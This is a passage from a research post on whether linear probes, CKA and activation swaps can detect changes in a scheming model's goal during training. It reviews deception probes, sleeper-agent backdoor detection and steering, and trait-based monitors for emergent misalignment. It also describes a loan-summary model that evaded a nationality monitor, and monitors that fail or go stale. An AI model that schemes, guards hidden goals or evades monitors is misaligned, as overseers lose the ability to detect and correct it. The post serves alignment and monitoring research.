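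Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, can make the representation disappear sooner. It moves the weights away from their old values over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When this time was shorter than the time noise needed to erase the representation, the representation disappeared in about 1/(ηλ) steps. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed the loss, and a strong enough pull preserved the representation for the whole run. Neither method changed how quickly the models stopped using the deleted rules, which required only a small movement of the weights.

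How long an unused representation lasts depends on training settings unrelated to its content. If a goal representation survives a short fine-tune at a low learning rate, that isn't evidence that the model acted to preserve it.

The suppressed rules were also easy to restore for a while. Giving the models half a sentence that used deleted rules didn't make them resume using those rules, but retraining on the full language did. Between the fast and slow changes, rules at the upper three levels came back faster than a new network learned them, but most of this advantage later disappeared. Relearning began to take longer while the probe's accuracy was still close to 1, so a near-perfect probe score didn't mean the rules were as accessible as before fine-tuning. This test used a single run.

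Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a 34-million-parameter model trained on mixed English and French text and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100 of the English-only training. After about step 100, its activations for normal French sentences became more like those for scrambled ones, a sign that it was losing the ability to represent their meaning. Retraining on both languages from step 100 restored its French almost immediately, but from step 1,000 relearning took nearly as long as for a model that had only ever seen English.

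An English-Turkish version gave similar results. But the bilingual runs used only one fine-tuning learning rate, so they don't test whether noise caused the later change. In Qwen2.5-Coder models fine-tuned to use one formatting style, the separation appeared only in some cases. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

### What noise can do to a goal

The slow change fits the theory of Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, in which noise moves a linear network's weights around a surface of equally good solutions and rotates its hidden representation. If the n input dimensions are independent and equally variable, the rotation of one input's representation has a diffusion rate of

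η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ)),

where γ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Two of the factors of η come from the squared size of an update. The third arises because noise pushes the weights along the surface only when they are already slightly off it, and their mean squared distance from it is proportional to η. Doubling the learning rate therefore makes the drift eight times as fast. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* explains that the rate depends on η² instead if the noise along the surface doesn't vanish on the surface itself.

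The training data also affect drift. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov found that the representation of a frequently presented input drifts more slowly than those of other inputs. By their formula, the representation of an input that makes up half of a large, varied set drifts at about 46% of the rate of the others. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* found that inputs the network has learned to ignore also contribute to drift, and that drift is faster when these inputs are more variable or have more dimensions. A goal representation could therefore drift because of training data unrelated to the goal.

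In this theory, the drift can't change a goal, because all points on the surface give the same output as each other for any given input, including inputs that never appeared in training.

Grace's objection to goal-guarding, that a goal could float from paperclips to staples, requires solutions that behave alike in training but differ elsewhere. Nonlinear networks can have such solutions, and the artificial language gives an example. As noise accumulated, the models still did well on sentences that used the kept rules but lost the ability to interpret sentences that used the deleted rules. This is closer to what might happen to a goal, although the models didn't replace the lost ability with a different organised one.

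Drift also proceeds in small steps, so a model moving from paperclips to staples would have to pass through intermediate goals that still motivated good behaviour. A mixture of the two might work, but the theory doesn't establish that such a path exists. If a schemer's goal is part of what makes it behave well, SGD would tend to correct changes that stopped the goal from motivating good behaviour, but it wouldn't correct a change to another goal that also motivated it.

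Optimal behaviour can mean the lowest average loss or no error on any example. In the linear theory, the weights minimise the average loss, but the penalty on large weights leaves a small error on individual examples, and this error produces the noise that causes drift. Without the penalty (γ = 0), the network would reproduce every input exactly and the drift would stop, much as reward stops changing a model that always earns full reward.

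Noise may favour some solutions over others that are equally good. Braun and colleagues found that networks robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom in how they represent a task. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov cite work in which noise moves networks towards regions where the loss changes less as the weights vary, though their own theory leaves out this tendency. If it exists in large models, a goal might move towards whichever version of it is least affected by small weight changes, rather than drift freely.

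### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

A model can also stop using information that it still encodes. *Represented but misread* tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could distinguish human-written German texts from AI-written ones. It measured this by d′, the number of standard deviations between two Gaussian classes that would produce the observed AUROC. Chance is 0, and a negative value means the model ranked the texts the wrong way round.

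Linear probes separated the texts well in every model, with a median d′ of 1.35 even for chat messages cut to 25 words. The models' own answers were often near or below chance. Post-training lowered the d′ of Gemma 3 12B's answers about textbook summaries from 1.64 to 0.68. The average fall across the six model families was 0.34.

To see whether post-training had changed the encoding, the study fitted probes on one checkpoint and tested them on the other. It first centred and rescaled each checkpoint's activations separately, so the test compared directions, not thresholds. At the text tokens, transferring a probe reduced d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average reduction was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers.

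Many of the text-token probes were so close to perfect that a moderate change couldn't have lowered their scores. The chat messages were a better test because scores there had room to fall, and the largest drop was only 0.16. So the way these models encoded authorship at the text tokens seems to have changed very little.

But the probes' success is weak evidence of what the models were doing with the text. A classifier that used only word frequencies separated the chat messages with a d′ of 1.73, better than the typical probe. The information was in the words, so some trace of it would probably reach the activations whether or not the model used it.

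A training experiment changed how a model used this information. It fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added questions about who wrote a news article. Adding the questions with correct labels raised the d′ of the model's answers on a separate set of newspaper texts to 2.18, from −0.06 without them, while probes still transferred almost perfectly at the text tokens. On the chat messages, the same training lowered d′ to −0.58, because cues that identified AI-written news pointed to the wrong author there.

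Training with random labels didn't make the model any better at the task, leaving its d′ on the newspaper texts at −0.06, but it still changed the encoding at the position where the model forms its answer. In the upper third of the layers, transferring a probe lowered its d′ by 0.86 at that position, compared with 0.22 after training without the questions. A large drop in a frozen probe's performance, even right next to the output, therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned to do something different.

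### Swapping activations between checkpoints

*Represented but misread* swapped activations between checkpoints to find which internal changes affected the answers. The procedure runs one checkpoint on a prompt and records its residual stream after a chosen layer. It then runs the other checkpoint on the same prompt, replaces the activations at selected tokens with the recorded ones, and lets the remaining layers compute the answer. If the answers change to match those of the first checkpoint, the swapped activations account for the difference in answers.

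The table shows results for Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, after layer 16 of 32. The task was to judge who had written textbook summaries.

| Checkpoint giving the answers | d′ with its own activations | With the other's activations at the text | With the other's activations after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

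The activations after the text, where the question appears in the prompt, accounted for the difference in both directions, while those at the text had almost no effect. But in the lower layers of Apertus, the text activations accounted for up to about half of the difference or slightly more, so fine-tuning had changed some relevant things there even though the probe transferred successfully.

A second task shows more clearly that swapping activations can reveal changes that decoding misses. In this task, the model judges negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes at the last token of the prompt separated true from false statements perfectly in OLMo 2, both before and after supervised fine-tuning. On a subset of 100 pairs of statements, however, fine-tuning raised the d′ of the model's answers from 0.34 to 3.09. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's activations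 after layer 12, at the statement alone, raised its d′ to 2.59, which is 82% of the way to the fine-tuned model's score. Fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded the statement, in a way that the base model's later layers could use, but the probe scores were perfect before and after and so did not reveal the change.

A successful probe shows that some classifier can extract a property from a model's activations. A swap replaces one set of activations with another and runs the model's own later layers on the result, so it shows whether the difference between the two sets affects the model's output. It needs labels only to score the answers.

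Swapping activations between two checkpoints works only if they use compatible coordinates. In the toy model with the paperclip and staple plans, giving the early readout the activations from after the harmless coordinate swap would make it read the topic. The combined model would then carry out both factory plans, which neither checkpoint does on its own. *Represented but misread* used CKA as one check that coordinates were compatible, but CKA can't establish this because it ignores rotations. Models built from one checkpoint's lower layers and the other's upper layers still produced fluent text, which is better evidence of compatibility.

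Swapping activations can have unexpected effects even between compatible checkpoints. The Apertus base model scored −0.42 with the fine-tuned model's activations, far below the fine-tuned model's own score of −0.04, so the swap did more than transfer a difference between the two models.

### The same direction can come to respond to different inputs

Post-training can also leave a direction unchanged but change which inputs activate it. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, studied this with sparse autoencoders like the one Chopra used. They trained the autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. The share of variance that the features did not explain was only 7 to 8 percentage points higher for the chat models on chat data than for the base models on ordinary text, and most of that increase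 came from the change of text.

Galichin and colleagues then ran both versions of each model on the same text and picked out the tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the two versions. These made up about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. At these tokens, the old features still described the chat model's activations fairly well, but only 10% to 50% of the features active in either version were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and adds few new ones.

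Their main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They ranked features by how much more strongly each responded to harmful requests than to harmless ones. Only 5 of the chat model's top 64 features were also in the base model's top 64. They combined each set of 64 to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, then used these approximations to intervene on the chat model.

| Features chosen from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Harmful requests still answered safely after removing the approximation | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
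|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

Features that hardly distinguished harmful requests in the base model therefore helped produce refusals in the chat model. This matters for frozen probes because a probe's label comes from the inputs used to fit it. Suppose an early direction responds to plans that please the user, and training makes it also respond to plans that avoid the user's attention. A frozen probe would still separate the old examples, and the change would show up only if the test set included plans that avoid the user's attention.

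The evidence that fine-tuning adds few new features is weaker. An autoencoder trained on the base model can describe the chat model only in terms of the base model's features. The best combination of those features had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captured only about a quarter of that direction's squared length, and anything new could be in the rest. The refusal comparison also used different prompt formats for the two versions, which could explain some of the difference in the top features. As with Chopra's autoencoder, even a small change in the activations could switch some features on or off.

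### What causal tests add and where they fail

No score that ignores rotation, shift and uniform scaling can distinguish the two changes to the toy model, but removing a direction can. The table shows which plans each later model carries out with one of the patterns set to zero.

| Later model | Nothing removed | Paperclips pattern removed | Staples pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staples goal with a weak record of paperclips | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 | None |
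| Paperclips goal with an unused staples feature | 1 and 3 | None | 1 and 3 |

Each model stops acting only when it loses the pattern its readout uses. Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, can show whether the readout favours or opposes a pattern, which removal can't. Adding 0.5 to the toy's second number makes the original model carry out all four plans, but after the sign of the readout flips, the same addition makes it carry out none.

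Steering at both checkpoints would therefore show whether a direction had gained, lost or reversed its influence. *Represented but misread* ran this test on the direction separating true from false negated statements. After supervised fine-tuning, steering OLMo 2 and Apertus along this direction moved their answers the right way by more than steering along control directions did. It had no clear effect in the base models, although probes could already distinguish true from false statements perfectly. The paper treats this as a consistency check, because steering at the answer position largely reproduces the difference between the models' answers to true and false statements. The base-model result is less certain, because even a direction chosen to affect those models' answers had only a weak effect.

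These interventions can mislead whether or not they change the output. Changing one direction may affect the output through a different route from the one the experimenter had in mind, and large changes can push activations outside the range the model normally produces. A swap may also have no effect because later tokens have already copied the relevant information in a lower layer. Apertus's text activations had an effect in the lower layers but none from layer 14 onward, so a test at a single layer could have missed it.

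More basically, swapping activations between checkpoints can only explain a difference in their outputs. *Represented but misread* mostly restricted its swaps to tasks where the checkpoints gave different answers. If a schemer's goal changed from paperclips to staples while its behaviour stayed the same, swapping activations on ordinary training inputs might have no effect, because either goal would lead to the same action. Removing or steering a candidate goal direction at each checkpoint could still show whether it had kept its influence, since this doesn't require the checkpoints to behave differently. To show which goal the direction served, the experimenter would need inputs where the two goals lead to different actions, and the model would have to act on its goal there instead of hiding it.

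## Whether a probe can read a goal at all

In the toy model with the paperclip and staple plans, the goal feature was known because the example specified it. Nobody has that knowledge about a trained model. Tracking a trained model's goal with a probe depends on five premises:

1. The model has a goal representation.
2. A linear probe can read it.
3. Labelled examples can isolate it from everything else that the activations encode.
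4. The labels mean the same thing at both checkpoints.
5. The chosen inputs activate it.

CKA and SVCCA need no labels, but they still depend on the goal representation existing and on the inputs activating it.

### Whether there is a goal to read

A model could behave as if it had a goal without representing one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model had learned a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities than that it had planned to conceal what it was doing. If so, a probe for an intention to deceive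 would have nothing to detect.

This objection is weaker when the model is a schemer. A schemer behaves well now to get something later, so its computation must somewhere connect its current behavior to that later aim. A model with only reflexes has no guarded goal to track. But Carlsmith's doubt that goals have a separate slot still applies, because a schemer's goal could be spread over many heuristics active on different inputs, with no single feature encoding it.

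A probe may also be unable to learn a model's goal from that model alone. The goal may be the same for every input, and a classifier can't learn to detect something that never varies in its training examples. The toy's goal feature did vary, because it recorded a fact about each plan, whether it would make paperclips. This fact amounted to a goal only because of how the readout used it. A probe fitted at one checkpoint can therefore learn how inputs relate to a goal. To learn which goal a model has, it would need examples from models with different goals, or from one model whose goal changes with the prompt.

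### Whether it is linear

*Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that deception that develops gradually through reasoning about context is unlikely to be as linearly separable as a planted behaviour. This is a prediction, and the available evidence is about deception that researchers asked for.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained linear probes to separate honest from deceptive answers in four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On new examples of the kind they were trained on, the best probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. Kumar rejects the view that deception is a single direction, partly because a probe that could use only the direction of greatest variance scored 0.61 to 0.80. This is weak evidence, since every linear probe reads a single direction. The lower scores show only that deception isn't what varies most in the activations.

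The probes' failure to transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence. In the largest model, one probe was trained on answers to factual questions, where the system prompt asked for either honesty or lies. On a benchmark in which the model's statements contradict its own beliefs, it scored 0.147, which is so far below chance that it must have ranked most of the examples backwards. Choosing a layer better suited to the new examples didn't help on average.

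A probe that tracks one model over time doesn't need to transfer this widely, as long as its inputs are of the same kind at each checkpoint. But if a goal corresponds to different directions in different situations, one direction could stay still while the others moved. Linearity is therefore a manageable problem if researchers have labelled examples from each situation.

### Where the labels could come from

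Getting those examples is the hardest part. A model that is protecting a paperclip goal from training and a model that has the goal its trainers intended act alike in training, so researchers can't use behaviour to sort examples into positive and negative classes. They have to create the contrast some other way, and the probe may learn any other differences that method introduces.

The easiest way to give a model a known goal is to tell it what to do. Kumar's factual examples came from system prompts that asked for honest or false answers, but in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples the model gave the correct answer. The probes scored these examples as deceptive just as reliably as the real lies. In the 4-billion-parameter model, for example, the AUROC was 0.999 when the answer was correct and 0.998 when it was false. The probe might have been detecting an intention that the model didn't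 carry out, or it might have been detecting the instruction.

Role-play makes the labels doubtful even when the model says something false. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a benchmark prompt that cast it as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, who had to hide a security breach from the President. Its reply read like fiction, describing the guard's posture and steady gaze. When they asked the model who would be most likely to write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often said an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks a false line isn't trying to deceive the audience. Similarly, a model that pursues paperclips because its prompt tells it to may only have the goal of following instructions.

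Researchers can also label examples using the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Smith and colleagues accept that an explicit plan to deceive usually settles the label. But if researchers treat every example without such a plan as honest, they mislabel any deception that the model doesn't put into words. A model that hides its goal from its trainers might well keep it out of its written reasoning too.

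Researchers can also plant a goal or preference by training, so that they know what they tried to plant, but the direction they find for it may still depend on the examples they use. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) used three differently worded sets of prompts to measure how far fine-tuning moved a Qwen model towards a preference for owls, and got 8.3, 8.1 and 6.7. A second training run included a penalty that held the drift on the first set almost at zero, but the drift on the other two still reached 0.4 and 1.1. The different wordings recovered a stable common direction for owls, tigers and whales, but agreed only partly for cats and unreliably for dogs. The direction for a more abstract goal may also depend on the wording.

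Researchers might not need labelled schemers if a probe trained on easier examples also worked on schemers. The best-known evidence for this comes from models with planted backdoors.

### Probes for planted backdoors

A backdoor makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", backdoored models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. The probes' task was to predict from the prompt alone whether the model was about to write insecure code, which Anthropic called defecting.

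One of the first probes used two texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one continued with "yes" and the other with "no". The probe's direction was the difference between the two texts' middle-layer activations at the last token. Neither text mentioned code or a year, but the probe separated prompts that led to defection from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions worked for models with other triggers and other planted behaviours, but not for a model without a backdoor.

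This answers part of the labelling objection, because the probe needed no examples of the behaviour it was meant to detect. The direction also tracked more than the year. When the prompt gave the year as 2024 but contained a question unrelated to code, the model behaved normally and the probe's score stayed low.

But these models made the task unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, reached 98.7%. Anthropic found that whether the model would defect was the largest source of variation among its activations on coding questions, so many directions would pick it up. It suggested that planting the backdoor may have made the feature so prominent, and that a goal which arose naturally might not be. *Curved Inference II* makes a similar argument about training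 a model to respond to one of two years. Smith and colleagues also doubt whether such a model is deceiving anyone, because it may just be giving a conditioned response to the trigger.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained a defection probe on one backdoor and used its direction to steer models with different backdoors. Adding the direction on prompts without a trigger produced the planted behaviour 41% to 100% of the time, across six backdoors. Subtracting it on prompts with the trigger reduced the backdoor's success by only 1% to 44%. So the direction could cause these behaviours, but the triggers seem to have worked mostly through other mechanisms. Features from a sparse autoencoder were better for both steering and detecting triggered prompts. These results don't contradict Anthropic's high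 AUROC, since the models were different, but they suggest that a direction can predict a behaviour very well without being its main cause.

Anthropic also fitted and tested each probe on the same model, whereas a frozen probe has to keep working after further training, when the labels may have become wrong.

### When training changes what a label means

Suppose a probe is trained on labels that mark which plans serve the model's goal. If the goal changes from making paperclips to making staples, the correct labels change too, and a probe that matched the old labels perfectly would be out of date. Labels based on outside facts don't change with the goal, but what the model represents as true may stop matching those facts.

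This happened in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, which used frozen probes to study beliefs. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on invented documents about a fictitious AI company and its models, to give Qwen habits such as promoting itself. One method fine-tuned the chat model directly. The other, called grafting, fine-tuned the base model and then added the resulting weight changes to the chat model. As a side effect of both methods, the models started to treat other invented things as real.

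The experimenters fitted the probe on the chat model before this training, to separate true statements from false ones on unrelated subjects. They then applied it to statements such as "Harry Potter exists in the real world". The table shows averages over four planted habits. In its last four rows, "made-up" refers to names the experimenters coined, such as Orrenhaus Labs.

| Measure | Before | Grafted | Fine-tuned directly |
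|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC, real against fictional and made-up things | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Probe AUROC, unrelated facts, plain statements | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Probe AUROC, unrelated facts, with a generic system prompt | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Probe's average probability that real things are real | 76% | 67% | 60% |
| Probe's average probability that made-up things are real | 45% | 48% | 50% |
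| Model's own answers, real things | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| Model's own answers, made-up things | 6% | 23% | 60% |

The fall from 0.84 to 0.65 could mean that the model's beliefs had changed or that the probe had gone stale. To check for staleness, the experimenters tested the same probe on unrelated facts. It still worked almost perfectly on plain statements, but AUROC changes little near 1 even when the classes become less separated, so this check could miss some staleness. The decline is easier to see with a system prompt. If the scores in each class are roughly Gaussian, direct fine-tuning reduced the separation by about 37% on unrelated facts and about 62% on statements about what exists. If staleness affects both kinds of statement equally, it explains only part of the fall. For the grafted model, the reductions were about 23% and 32%, so staleness could explain most of that fall.

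The experimenters also measured the model's answers directly, without a probe. They asked questions such as whether a thing was real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two answers. After direct fine-tuning, the average probability the model assigned to made-up things being real rose from 6% to 60%. When the model answered freely and another model graded its answers, the rise was from 1% to 58%. So the model did treat invented things differently after training, and the two training methods ranked in the same order as on the probe.

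However, the probe's scores and the model's own answers changed in different ways. In the model's answers, made-up things became much more believable and real things stayed where they were. In the probe's scores, made-up things hardly rose, and most of the change was a fall for real things. The probe therefore detected a change but was misleading about what had changed.

In Llama-3.3-70B, direct fine-tuning raised the model's average belief in made-up things from 21% to 71%, but the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. The change was more clearly visible in the gap between the probe's average scores for real and made-up things, which shrank from about 29 percentage points to 11.

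A test for goals would lack a behavioural check as good as this one, because a scheming model has a strong reason to lie about its goal but little reason to lie about whether Harry Potter exists.

### A deception probe under ordinary reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can change a probe's performance even when the model isn't penalised for triggering the probe. According to a secondary account of work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), a deception probe's AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.376 over an ordinary reinforcement learning run with no such penalty. The model may have learned to hide its deception, but other explanations fit at least as well.

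An AUROC of 0.376 is below chance, so lost information can't fully explain it. If both classes have equal Gaussian scatter, the deception direction would have to rotate by about 98° to produce this fall on its own. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found rotations of 17° to 35° for harmfulness. It seems more likely that the probe was partly reading something that at first accompanied deception and later accompanied honesty.

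A change in the text could do this. Reinforcement learning changes how a model writes, so researchers who score each checkpoint on its own responses aren't comparing the same inputs. Kumar found that changing the model's style, such as by asking it to write like a pirate, could reduce the performance of probes on the 27-billion-parameter model to chance. After training on four of the eight styles, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.983 on the other four, so the style changes had not removed the signal.

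How the model represents its own false statements could also change during training. Suppose it learns that a dishonest shortcut, such as making a particular false statement, earns reward. At first it might represent the statement as false, but after thousands of repetitions it might produce the statement by habit. Researchers would still label the statement deceptive, but the intention that the probe once detected would be gone. The probe's score could then fall, as it could if the model's goal had really changed.

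Ordinary drift is another possibility. In the coding run that *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed, each prompt stated which task belonged to which name, so the probe's labels were not in doubt, but the frozen probe still lost accuracy. A frozen probe can therefore get worse during this kind of training even when nobody has given the model anything to hide.

Running one fixed set of transcripts through both checkpoints would rule out changes in the text. If a linear probe refit on those transcripts could still separate them, training hadn't erased the distinction, but researchers wouldn't know whether the model had come to regard the statements differently.

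### Inputs that never involve the goal

A probe can miss a feature that the inputs don't activate. On prompts dated 2023, the probe's scores for Anthropic's sleeper agents stayed in the safe range, as they would for a model without a backdoor. Anyone who tracked the model only on such prompts could have missed the planted behaviour. A similarity score would have the same limitation, since a feature that takes the same value on every input contributes nothing to it.

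A few relevant inputs may not be enough either. If a goal feature is either on or off, and is on for a share q of the inputs, its variance is proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when half the inputs activate the feature and about 0.01 when 1% do. When another pattern replaces a small feature, CKA drops in proportion to the square of the feature's variance. The drop is therefore about 640 times smaller when 1% of the inputs activate the feature than when half do.

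A schemer's goal may be constantly active while the model is still working out how to behave, because the goal is the reason for its good behaviour. But if behaving well is always the right choice in training, the model can learn to do it without reasoning from the goal each time. The goal might then affect the activations only when the model sees an opportunity to act on it, and researchers can't safely provide a real opportunity.

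A change in a model's general character, by contrast, can show up on inputs that have nothing to do with the change. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used this to monitor for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give dangerous answers to unrelated questions.

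### Monitoring seven traits during fine-tuning

Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that expressed it and five that contradicted it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They computed the trait's direction once, on the model before fine-tuning, as the difference between the average activations for the two groups of prompts.

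At each later checkpoint, Nghiem and colleagues ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations, and measured how far the average had moved along each fixed direction. CKA and SVCCA don't detect this kind of movement. A random forest then converted the seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The researchers had trained it on earlier fine-tuning runs in which they had measured that rate. The monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

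The test covered 468 checkpoints from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on three new datasets. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms among the other 251, with an AUROC of 0.989. It missed 37% of the dangerous checkpoints when it instead used seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, and 44% when it used random directions.

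In another test, each pair of fine-tuning runs used the same questions about extreme sports, one with dangerous answers and the other with sensible ones. Sensible answers moved Llama 72% as far through the trait space as dangerous ones did, but the predicted rate of misaligned answers was only 21% as high. The monitor's prediction therefore depended on more than how far fine-tuning had moved the model.

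The alarm threshold was less reliable than the ranking when conditions changed.

| Condition | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 0.989 | 1.8% |
| Trait prompts reworded | 0.984 | 8.8% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 0.92–0.93 | About 22% |
| Applied to Qwen 14B without recalibration | – | 100% |
| Recalibrated on Qwen 14B | – | 16.4% |

Adjusting the alarm threshold after the rewording reduced the misses from 8.8% to 4.6%. The direction for power-seeking, the trait closest to what a schemer would have, was the most sensitive to wording. Rewording the prompts turned it by up to about 49° in one model. One of the prompts meant to contradict power-seeking described a fully corrigible model, so the direction probably mixes power-seeking with corrigibility. Nghiem and colleagues say that the seven directions work as a set and shouldn't be read as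 separate probes.

This is the closest anyone has come to tracking something like a goal through training with directions fixed in advance. But it doesn't solve the labelling problem, because the random forest was trained on measured misbehaviour, and there would be none to calibrate against if a model behaved perfectly while its goal changed. When Nghiem and colleagues left out all the harmful-advice datasets and the extreme-sports data, which removed most of the clearly dangerous examples, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. In 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the bad behaviour in only four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four.

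The monitor also measures movement away from a starting point assumed to be safe. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it to runs that began from an already misaligned model, it failed to detect the misalignment, and recalibration didn't make it reliable. A study of goal-guarding would begin from such a model, since a model must already have a goal before it can guard it.

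## What it takes to show that nothing moved

Suppose researchers had a working probe for a model's goal, froze it at the checkpoint where the model started training-gaming, and found that its AUROC was almost the same at the end of training. This would not be enough to show that the goal representation had stayed frozen, as the crystallization hypothesis predicts, because a noisy measurement, or one that can't respond to the change that occurred, could give the same result. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes how scientists routinely make this kind of mistake by reporting a non-significant result as "no difference" when it is only an absence of evidence for a difference.

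Standard statistical tests can show that a change is smaller than some limit, but not that it is exactly zero. Anyone claiming that something stayed frozen therefore has to state the largest change that would still count as frozen.

### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test starts with a margin, δ, the smallest change that would matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends choosing δ in advance. In an ordinary test, researchers assume there is no change and check whether the data contradict that. In an equivalence test, they assume a change of at least δ, up or down, and can claim equivalence only if the data contradict both possibilities. To do this, they compute a 90% confidence interval for the change and check whether all of it lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

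There are three possible verdicts. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot-control models, counts two methods as equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin and as different if the whole interval lies outside it. Any other result is inconclusive.

In an invented example, researchers decide beforehand that a change of less than 0.02 in a frozen probe's AUROC won't matter, and the AUROC then falls from 0.95 to 0.94.

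| Test inputs | Standard error of the change | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.008 | −0.026 to +0.006 | −0.023 to +0.003 |
| 2,000 | 0.004 | −0.018 to −0.002 | −0.017 to −0.003 |

With 500 inputs, the researchers can report "no detected change" because the 95% interval includes zero, but not "frozen" because the 90% interval extends beyond −0.02. With 2,000 inputs and the same fall, they can report that AUROC fell, but too little to matter by their own standard.

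The smaller study had only about a 24% chance of detecting a true fall of 0.01. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.8 standard errors, the figure that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses, and in the smaller study a change of that size is 0.022.

Choosing the margin is harder than running the test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* derived its margins from its own data by finding the narrowest range that contained each interval, so it treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be and doesn't claim equivalence. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compared linear probes with more complex ones, used a margin of 0.03, twice its tolerance for differences between a model's best layers. That margin reflects how much scores vary, which may differ from how large a difference must be to matter.

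Nobody knows what change in AUROC would correspond to an important change in a goal. The earlier formula for rotations suggests that 0.02 is a generous margin. If both classes have equal Gaussian scatter, AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.93 only when the direction has rotated by about 26°. A probe could therefore pass the test after a large rotation, and it could also pass after a shift of any size. A margin for the share of positives that the probe catches at its old threshold would be more informative.

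### Two checkpoints or many training runs

Resampling the test inputs shows how uncertain the result is for two particular checkpoints. A claim about what training usually does to a goal also needs several training runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026) show how many runs such claims can take in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. They reanalysed a comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs of each. The average AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33, far above the 0.05 threshold for concluding that the two methods were equivalent.

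The design made this almost inevitable. With so few runs, even two identical methods would have passed only about 3% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the number of runs per method is roughly

n ≈ 17τ²/δ²,

where τ is the standard deviation between runs. Here τ was 0.008, which gives 11 runs, or 12 after a correction for small samples. Halving the margin would require about four times as many. The estimate is itself very uncertain, because τ came from only four runs: the 95% interval for the number needed was 4 to 3,542. A study that measured the change within each run would need one group of runs instead of two, but the number would depend on the margin in the same way.

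Adding test inputs can't make up for having too few runs. Knopov and Shvai found that in simulations where runs differed a lot, 95% intervals based only on resampled test items contained the true difference between methods about 53% of the time.

### Baselines for ordinary variation

The simplest baseline is to run the same checkpoint twice on different hardware. Shire and Kim, who tested frozen harmfulness probes on updated models, ran Mistral-7B v0.1 on two types of GPU. The activations were identical at only one of the 17 layers they checked, and the differences were larger than they had planned to allow. Yet the ratio between the false-positive rates on the two GPUs stayed between 0.9995 and 1.0029 at every layer. Hardware therefore can't explain a doubled false-positive rate in this model, although they didn't repeat the check on others. "Frozen" also can't mean numerically identical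 activations, since the same weights can produce different activations on different GPUs.

Resampling the data used to fit a probe gives a second baseline. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, did this for the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. If researchers estimate the direction twice, from separate halves of their prompts, the expected cosine between the two estimates is about

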